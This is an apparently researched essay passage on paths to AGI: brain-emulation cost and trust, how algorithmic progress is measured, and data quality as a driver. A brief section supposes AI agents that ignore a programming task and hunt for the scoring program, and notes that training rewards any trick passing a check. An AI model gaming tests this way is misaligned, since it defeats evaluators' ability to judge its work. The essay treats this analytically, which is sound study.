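Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous tissue, could address the memory problem directly. They compute only when a signal arrives. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 of these machines for the neurons, but 1,300 for the synapses. Detailed neurons are also hard to simulate on these chips because their voltages change continuously, even when no signals arrive.

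The largest possible saving would come from distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the em. Carlsmith's central estimate for Open Philanthropy, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, is the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks without reproducing how the brain achieves it. If a distilled em needed only that much, it would run on about ten H100s for $20 an hour, and the million-chip fleet could run 100,000 of them.

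But the smaller network has to learn from the large one. Training it to imitate a few seconds of a person's responses might be fairly cheap. To capture how beliefs and attachments change over a year, the trainers might have to run the full em for that year, which would cost $350 million at human speed and make a person live through the year to produce training data. A network that matches only the outputs also simulates the person rather than emulating them, which weakens the main reason for wanting an em.

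### Would it have human values?

If AGI is available at a fraction of the price, the best reason to build an em is that it might be easier to trust. A developer who builds AI from scratch has to train it to care about other people, then judge from its behaviour and partial inspection whether the training worked. An em's concern for others would come from the same circuits as the original person's. Its makers could also choose someone whom friends and colleagues had observed for decades. Supporters have proposed using ems of such people to oversee AI during a dangerous period, making them gradually more intelligent, or studying them as working examples of human values.

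The argument is sound for a perfect copy, but a nearly perfect one might behave quite differently. The memo distinguishes how neurons respond from moment to moment, which seems robust, from how they change over hours and days, which doesn't. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But antidepressants alter emotional responses, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An em with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after years on an untested drug.

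Most people who take antidepressants keep their friends and their principles, so an error the size of those drugs' effects would not make an em inhuman. But an em's errors could be larger than a common drug's effects, and they could build up over months. In the most advanced test that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a model has to predict 30 seconds of a larval zebrafish's brain activity. A test of whether someone is still honest after a year would take much longer and have no agreed pass mark.

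Engineers could fill gaps in the learning rules by training the em until it performed well, as they do with other AI. Each gap they filled this way would make the em more capable and less like a copy of the person.

Scientists also disagree about how much of a person's character depends on the body. Hormones and metabolism affect mood and drive, so some think a faithful em would need a detailed copy of the original body's chemistry. Others reply that people lose limbs and organs, or replace a damaged inner ear with an implant, and remain themselves. The second group has the better case on memory and identity, but the first may be right about temperament, which matters more here.

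Even a perfect copy would live in conditions no human has known. At a thousand times human speed, waiting one minute for an ordinary person to reply would feel like almost 17 hours. Hanson's ems sometimes agree to enter simulations they can't tell from reality, so they behave well in strange situations in case someone is testing them. He expects them to regard the end of a spur, a short-lived copy, as forgetting an afternoon rather than as death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his view that deleting a copy made hours ago is "a rather small loss" and responds, "Really?" Asking people today can't settle this, because their feelings about death developed in a world without copies. A person's record of good conduct is also weaker evidence of how a copy will behave if the copy expects to be deleted at the end of the day.

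Competition would also determine whose values survive. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how typical humans do, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thinks they would pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who never complain. Hanson allows for selection, and expects ems to be unusually conscientious, religious and hard-working, with values closer to those of farmers than of modern city-dwellers. He says they would reject many values his readers cherish. They disagree mostly about degree. Hanson expects copies of 1,000 people to earn most of the wages. On either account, the "human values" that survived would be those of the few people who were most profitable to copy.

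The memo goes further and questions whether an em would be more trustworthy than an AI system at all, since developers can inspect language models and put great effort into testing them. This somewhat understates the case for ems, because an em's owner could also record every simulated neuron. Still, a supporter of ems has to show that the copy is accurate, which nobody can yet do even for a worm. The supporter also has to show that the person was trustworthy and that the em would stay accurate and trustworthy when copied and sped up.

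### What the brain settles and what the chips settle

Of the seven properties, emulation would most directly determine how humanlike the system is, within the limits of the copy's accuracy. It would also determine how the system learns. An em would learn from experience at a human rate in subjective time, and Hanson expects it to become too inflexible for work after a few subjective centuries. Copying an em would pass on its skills instantly, but only together with the rest of the person. If one copy learned French and another learned law, nobody would know how to combine them into a French-speaking lawyer.

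The price, speed and number of ems would depend mainly on computing power, although the brain determines how much computation each em needs. An owner of language models can use a smaller one for routine tasks, but an em's owner would have to run the whole brain, including the parts that control breathing and balance, unless distillation works. How suddenly ems appeared would depend on which of scanning, cell models and cheap hardware was ready last.

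Ownership of an em is split between the scan and the chips that run it. At the New Carlisle data centre's prices, the 20,000 chips for one em would cost about $1 billion, so at first only governments and the largest companies could run one. Storing one is much easier, because its few petabytes fit in a modest data centre. A thief could keep a copy for years until running it became affordable. Hanson expects most ems to fear such theft, because a stolen copy could be tortured, enslaved or made to reveal secrets. Legislators will have to decide whether even the lawful holder of the file may run, sell or delete the person in it.

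## What better algorithms contribute and how it is measured

A brain emulation copies the brain's algorithm, and its makers can change little of it. Developers who build AI from scratch can change the network's design, the training method, the text it learns from and the software around it. People who think algorithmic insight will shape AGI most expect these changes to matter more than extra chips. Researchers compare the two by estimating how much extra computing power would produce the same gain as an algorithmic improvement.

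### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose the old way of training needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new way needs only 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is

10<sup>24</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>23</sup>) = 2.

The developer can train an equally good model for half the cost, or spend the same amount and get a model that would once have required twice the computing.

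*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes measuring gains this way on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Three well-known refinements together produced a gain of about 3.5. Another, multi-query attention, made no difference to the computing power needed for training. It reduces the memory a model needs, which matters a great deal only in large models.

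The measured gain can also depend on the level of performance used for comparison. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI later showed that such estimates can differ about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. An early model can reach an easy target with only a little more computing than a newer one, so newer methods seem to add little. It might never reach a hard target however much computing it used, in which case the measured gain has no upper limit.

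### The estimate of 22,000-fold

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided relying on a single target by fitting one formula to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They recorded how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They then took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, with effective values that grow over time:

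*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* × e<sup>*g*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* × e<sup>*h*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>.

Here *Y* is the year a model came out, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which better algorithms get more out of each parameter and each token. The best fit implied that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

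That trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. The computing used for training grew about a millionfold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supplied about 42% of the combined growth, and computing power the rest.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Anson Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000 in their data, and they warned that some improvements might work only at large scale. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the measured growth rate as much as nine times too high. Ho conceded in an essay for Epoch AI that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

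### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

If algorithms really improved 22,000-fold, we should be able to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the method for tracking word order or the rule for adjusting parameters. They then measured how much more computing the altered model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much.

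The older networks in the comparison were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Switching to the Transformer and adding later refinements gave a combined gain of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7. Improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying published gains together will overestimate the total. Even with generous allowances for better data and other factors they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 at this small scale.

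They then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and fitted the results to

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−*a*</sup>,

where *L* and *C* are the loss and the training computation, as before, 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect model and *A* is a constant for each type of network. The exponent *a*, which sets how fast the loss falls, was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain proportional to

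*C*<sup>1 − 0.067/0.093</sup> = *C*<sup>0.28</sup>,

with *C* as the LSTM's budget. The Transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. Undoing the refinements that researchers have made to the Transformer since 2017 barely changed its exponent, so those refinements are worth about the same at any size.

The second scale-dependent improvement was the corrected advice from Hoffmann and colleagues on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. Developers following the older advice from Kaplan and colleagues had made their models too large and trained them on too little text, and they could fix this without a new kind of network. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the gain from this correction is 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.4 at 10<sup>22</sup> and about 18 at 10<sup>24</sup>.

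Finally, they extended both trends to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. The change from LSTMs to Transformers had a gain of 352 and the corrected budget a gain of 3.7, out of a reconstructed total of 3,360. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 0.88.

Two changes thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 might come from better data, inventions outside the study or errors in the exponents.

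This is a large conclusion to draw from very small experiments. The biggest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. The LSTM results stop below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the headline figure is extrapolated about five powers of ten beyond the data. With the measured losses at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP held fixed, the total gain would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

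The direction of the result is better supported than its size. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The two changes also accounted for most of the progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

Scale-dependent inventions benefit large developers more than small ones. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the whole period's algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. A company at the frontier gets a gain in the thousands from the same published papers. Small developers may also fail to recognise an important invention, because it can look useless in any experiment they can afford.

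DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows that better algorithms can greatly reduce the need for chips, but that scale still matters. Josephson notes that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek's most helpful techniques work best in large models, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

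In Yudkowsky's inequality, computing power and knowledge are separate quantities, but the benefit of some algorithmic improvements depends on scale. If budgets kept growing for five years without any new ideas, the advantage of today's models over LSTMs would still grow, and anyone who measured progress against LSTMs would report that algorithms were improving. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this effect for mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters on each token. As budgets grow, these models' gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but that rise doesn't help a developer who would never train an LSTM today. Their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

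### Comparing 809 released models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used finished models instead of experiments. They collected the test scores and training computation of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They fitted the equation

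ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub> *C* + period + company + remainder.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score *y*, corrected for guessing. It is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the company term captures a developer's private techniques, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model.

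The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training computation grew about 5,000-fold between them, while shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in computing. The equation converts both into log-odds:

- computing: 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(5,000) = 0.79 × 3.7 = 2.9;
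- shared progress: 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(7.5) = 0.79 × 0.88 = 0.7.

OpenAI's private techniques added another 0.3 relative to Meta's. These three contributions add up to more than the actual rise because, compared with Llama 2, GPT-4.5 did 1.3 worse than its size, date and maker would predict. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power.

That share is probably too high. The slope of 0.79 comes from all 809 models, many of them small. For the major developers' larger models, the paper's appendix gives a slope of 0.47. At that slope, 5,000 times as much computing adds 1.7 instead of 2.9, and shared progress is about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Computing is still the largest contributor, but algorithms contribute much more than the 0.79 slope implies.

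The figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published the real one. It is 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about 200 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, the contribution of computing falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and most of GPT-4.5's puzzling shortfall disappears.

Algorithms matter more when the aim is to reach an existing level of ability with less computation. By the end of the period, the smallest model from the major developers that scored at least 15% on the test needed one-fiftieth of the training computation used by the first of their models to do so. Shared progress and private techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. Efficiency also varied within individual companies. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th.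 Some of that spread may come from models tuned for other work.

The study leaves out models that reason at length before answering, because the data did not include the computation they use for that reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten such models back, frontier progress depended less on training computation. On a second test, of competition mathematics, shared progress was 11-fold and the spread between models was 186-fold. The results therefore describe how developers improved models up to early 2025, before long reasoning became normal at the frontier.

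### The dispute over the yearly rate

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the published numbers for how fast algorithms improve measure different things, and sorts the improvements into five kinds.

1. Changes to the core learning method, such as the design of the network. Apart from the Transformer itself and the corrected budget advice, he thinks these have been worth perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
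2. Methods that let a model handle long texts. He considers them very important but knows of no good measurement.
3. Optimisations for particular chips. These take endless work but have a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip.
4. Better training data, including text written by paid experts and distillation from larger models.
5. Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning and the use of tools.

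The five kinds overlap. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned from games it played against itself, so a better algorithm produced better data. The list is still useful because the kinds behave differently. For example, a better network design carries over to a new chip, but an optimisation for the old chip may lose its value.

Byrnes uses the list to challenge two well-known rates. He says the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs as compute budgets rose. One reader replied that the study's data included models of many sizes from each period, so the formula should be able to separate the effect of time from that of scale. This is true in principle, but size and date were so closely correlated that the separation is very uncertain. Ho now accepts that scale-dependence and better data explain much of what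 he measured, though he considers the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues too small to settle the matter.

The other rate comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Byrnes suspects double counting. A company might use 60% of its chips' top speed, buy more chips, and drop to 40% because the chips spend longer communicating. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but the company has already counted all the new chips as growth in computing.

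Published figures give this suspicion some support. In large training runs between 2019 and 2025, developers reported using between 30% and 55% of their chips' top speed, and the share did not rise steadily. But the reader who collected those figures also listed about fifteen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a method of adjusting parameters said to give a twofold gain by itself. Amodei can also see unpublished results at Anthropic, whereas Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model. Outsiders can't tell which of them is closer to the truth.

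The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training computation that models needed to reach a given test score between 2023 and 2025. This fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. The paper's forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

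This method counts all five kinds of improvement, and it can give absurd results when the data are sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Ho points out for Epoch AI that, taken literally, this is a 244 million-fold (5<sup>12</sup>) improvement a year. Distillation also inflates the rate, because the usual estimates leave out the computation used to train the larger model. Ho's best guess, which also covers data and later stages of training, is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

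Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates of computing needs, one for running models and three for training them. His central figure is an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, and he notes that his sources differ by a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold, but takes that range from a single 2024 study.

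| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the corrected budget advice | About 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over an LSTM at growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Amodei | His guess for all improvements in 2025 | 4-fold |
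| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training, including data | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The rates suit different uses, and those for catching up, near the bottom of the table, are the ones to use when estimating how soon other developers could reproduce an AGI. If the first AGI took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, a 20-fold yearly gain would cut that to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two, which many organisations could afford. With a 2.5-fold yearly gain, other developers would still need 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after two years.

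The catch-up rates are less relevant to predicting how soon AGI will arrive, because a small model can't learn by distillation from a larger one that doesn't exist yet. Lower rates are safer for that prediction, though they may miss a real recent acceleration. Byrnes, who expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, would not extend any of these trends to it.

### What efficiency figures leave out

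The method assumes that the old algorithm could match the new one if it had enough computing power. Sometimes an older system's performance levels off, and no amount of extra computing brings it up to the newer one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is then undefined. Doing the same work with less computing is different from doing better work, even if both improve benchmark results. Tadepalli makes a similar point about people. He finds it implausible that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, though standard models of research imply this.

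Training on human feedback is an example. A model that has learned only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This makes the model far more useful to an employer, but it may not make it better at predicting ordinary text, which is what Ho and colleagues measured.

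Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes a model's abilities more directly. The model writes many attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI estimates that this approach improved the first reasoning models' results on science and mathematics questions about as much as ten times the training computation would have. That comparison works only for tests on which older models already had some success, and it leaves out the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

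Both techniques seem to need a capable model to start from. Ho suggests that human feedback and reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers might have tried the right idea years earlier and given it up.

Methods for handling long texts can shrink the cache that every copy of a model keeps, which affects both how many copies an owner can run and what each can do. Multi-query attention does this by letting parts of the network share stored information, though it reduces quality somewhat. Later designs recovered most of that quality and kept the cache small. Another technique, YaRN, adapts a model trained mostly on short passages to much longer ones. DeepSeek used it to extend a model's context from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 with only 2,000 more training steps. For an AGI that has to remember a month's work, methods like these could matter more than another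 twofold saving in training compute.

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter just as much. It passes the model its inputs, carries out its actions and selects which parts of the record the model receives at each step. For example, a model might solve 60% of the puzzles in a test with a plain harness and 95% with one that keeps better track of what the model has already tried.

The model is the same, so the whole difference comes from the harness. The lower score is more useful for comparing several companies' models, because every model can be run with the same plain harness. An employer would care more about the higher score, if the better harness works as well outside the test. None of the studies of training efficiency would record this improvement, because training did not change. The improvement could also spread quickly, since a company can copy a good harness without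 retraining its model.

### Training as a source of conduct

Training methods also affect how a system behaves. A system built from scratch acquires its habits from the text it learns to predict and from what its developers reward afterwards, which can differ from what they want. If the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, training encourages confidence whether or not the answer is right. If a program checks only the final result, training also encourages any trick that passes the check.

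Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents can program, and some of them ignore the task and search for the program that scores it. Extensive training by reward would be a plausible cause, because it reinforces behaviour that scores well. But the agents' behaviour alone wouldn't prove this, since the design of the test might also have contributed. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same test on versions of the model with different amounts of reward training.

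## Data and stored knowledge as a rival explanation

The text a model learns from shapes its behavior, and it may also explain most of its ability. On this view, a system's stored knowledge matters more than its design or the number of chips it runs on. The idea is much older than language models. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form a computer could reason with.

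### Cyc, a hand-built store of knowledge

Before Cyc, Lenat built EURISKO, a program that searched for ideas using heuristics (rules of thumb about which steps are worth trying) and could invent new heuristics. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat believed EURISKO would reason just like a human if it had the knowledge humans have. Cyc was his attempt to supply that knowledge.

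*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff read random passages and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The groom led the horse into the barn while its head was wet," "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof," "its" refers to the barn. Writers don't explain this because readers already know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff made each such fact as general as they could ("animals have heads"), translated it into formal logic and typed it into Cyc.

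Software then drew conclusions from these entries. Suppose a person watches their daughter take her first step. Cyc's rules might include that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. Together they imply that the person is probably smiling. Cyc can list every rule it used, so a user who doubts the answer can check those rules for mistakes.

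In 1993 Lenat and R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck in AI, and dismissed work on architecture, implementation and representation as "empty AIR". But Cyc turned out to need a lot of architecture, because a general method of deduction was far too slow for its expressive logic. The team wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. Lenat admits in a footnote that the team had quietly switched off the general method about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row that fell back on it had timed out.

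Hanson defended Cyc in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he summed up Lenat's lesson from EURISKO as "architecture is overrated". He argued that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so people must enter knowledge by hand until the systems know enough to read and ask questions for themselves. He expected AI systems to use Cyc's database long before they could use random human writing. One reader asked whether an AI might skip the curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly what language models later did. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

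Cyc found some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company called Lucid used it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. Other researchers showed little interest, possibly because Cyc was a closed system, as *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start to learn by reading and by running its own experiments, according to an extract from an essay by Yuxi Liu in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). In *Cyc*, Liu counts 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but finds no evidence of general intelligence.

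That comes to about $7 a rule. Language models still rely on Lenat's premise, but people don't have to type in the knowledge. Hardly anyone writes that barns have no heads, but a model that hasn't learned this will predict sentences about barns badly, and training will correct it. Hanson was therefore right that an AI needs a vast store of human knowledge, but wrong about where it would come from.

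### Better data counted as better algorithms

Forecasters usually attribute AI progress to more computing power and to "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued on his blog that much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compared Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have practically the same design and training method, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge thinks a model trained on Llama 2's kind of data would need many orders of magnitude more computing power to match Qwen3.

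Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of synthetic data (text that AI models write for training), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to the gains of a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't cover that knowledge.

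Developers also buy data. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers, at around $1 billion each. Doctors and scientists write questions with worked answers, and programmers build practice environments, such as copies of Amazon or Airbnb, where a model can attempt tasks and receive rewards. Millidge sees this as a return to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that stored specialists' rules. Experts now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules, but developers still pay people to put knowledge into machines, as Lenat did.

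Millidge concedes he offers no detailed evidence. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also thinks better data might account for most software progress. Epoch AI's older *Revisiting algorithmic progress* credits data with only about 10% of progress in image classification, and computing and algorithms with about 45% each. But that 10% covers the growing size of datasets, whereas Millidge is mostly talking about their quality.

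Some readers took the work of Gundlach and colleagues as support for Millidge's argument. A co-author disagreed in a reply to Millidge's forum post, noting that the paper had measured loss rather than performance on tests.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel published such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, his team chose one openly published model recipe (a network design with its training settings) and one public dataset. They trained combinations of these recipes and datasets at computing budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

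The team couldn't compare these models by their loss because they had learned from different kinds of text. Instead, it used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests of mostly multiple-choice questions, to calculate how much computing each improvement saved. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold for the same change in recipe.

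The earlier dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later one, UltraFineWeb, comes from a much wider scrape of the web. Its makers filtered the pages with a program they had trained to recognise text that improves a model's performance.

Better data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. However, the computing savings from better recipes and better data overlap. Multiplying the two savings would give a 44-fold gain, but the team measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. On these figures, a developer who already had the 2025 data would reduce computing needs only about 1.25-fold further by adopting the 2025 recipe.

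The experiment's largest budget was about a hundred-millionth of what the biggest training runs now use, and Patel's team expects data quality to matter less in large models. Junk crowds out useful text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can absorb almost everything. Filtering too strictly also forces a developer to train a large model on the same text repeatedly.

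The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests the sort of English found on ordinary web pages. A test of legal knowledge might have reversed the order. The team also left out synthetic data, new writing by experts and reinforcement learning, which it credits with many of the gains of the past two years.

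Patel's team rejects the conclusion that data engineers produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 and that model designers hardly mattered. As training runs grow, the corrections to the parameters can explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes impossibly slow. Much of the research on model design has removed such obstacles. Most of them don't arise in a run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, so the experiment captures little or none of the benefit of removing them. An old recipe might train a small model quite well but be unable to use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at all.

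The experiment also excludes the two inventions that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Every recipe is already a Transformer, and the team chose the best model size for every run, so even the 2019 recipe benefited from the corrected budget advice from 2022. The 3.7-fold gain therefore measures only later refinements. The experiment is still a fair test of Millidge's claim, which concerns the past few years, and his claim held at this scale.

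### How much people learn from how little

Lenat thought machines learn slowly because they know so little. Large language models now know more facts than any person, but they need far more text than a child does. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> words for early childhood and 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> for many current models, or 10,000 to a million times as many.

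Developers give models that much text partly because they can, so the ratio doesn't show how little text a model needs. Other researchers have limited the text to what a child might hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any test of syntax. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words also helps less than one might expect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a model trained on about 230 billion words scored 80.5% on a grammar test where guessing gives about 50%. The paper treats its comparison with children as rough, because children also see, touch and talk to people.

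Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared how the two learn over time. He used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

*t*<sup>*κ*</sup>,

where *t* is the child's age and *κ* measures acceleration. If *κ* is 1, each hour of listening counts as much as the last, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At *κ* = 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo.

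Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. Their *κ* stayed close to 1, so the kind of text models are usually trained on doesn't fully explain the difference. The comparison is not exact, because he measured which words children say, whereas for models he measured how well they predict words. He also has no experiment that isolates the cause of the children's acceleration.

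One of his suggestions is that children use the language they already know to work out new words, which is Lenat's theory applied to people. But the GPT-2 models also knew more words as training went on, and this didn't make them learn faster. Stored knowledge evidently helps only a learner that can use it while learning, and whether a learner can do so may depend on its design. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that the most promising improvements in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, came from changes to the architecture and the training objective.

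In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, O'Neill accepts the gap but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". He calls the training process grotesque but distinguishes it from the model it produces. A finished model can learn from examples in its input without its parameters changing, and an employer would care about that kind of learning too.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and a GPT model with an ideal statistical reasoner in the Number Game, where players see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which others belong. People came close to the ideal reasoner's judgments after one example, while the GPT model needed about four. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did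 better than people while learning a task, but their performance fell sharply when they were tested on it. Both studies used narrow laboratory tasks, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Where more data could come from

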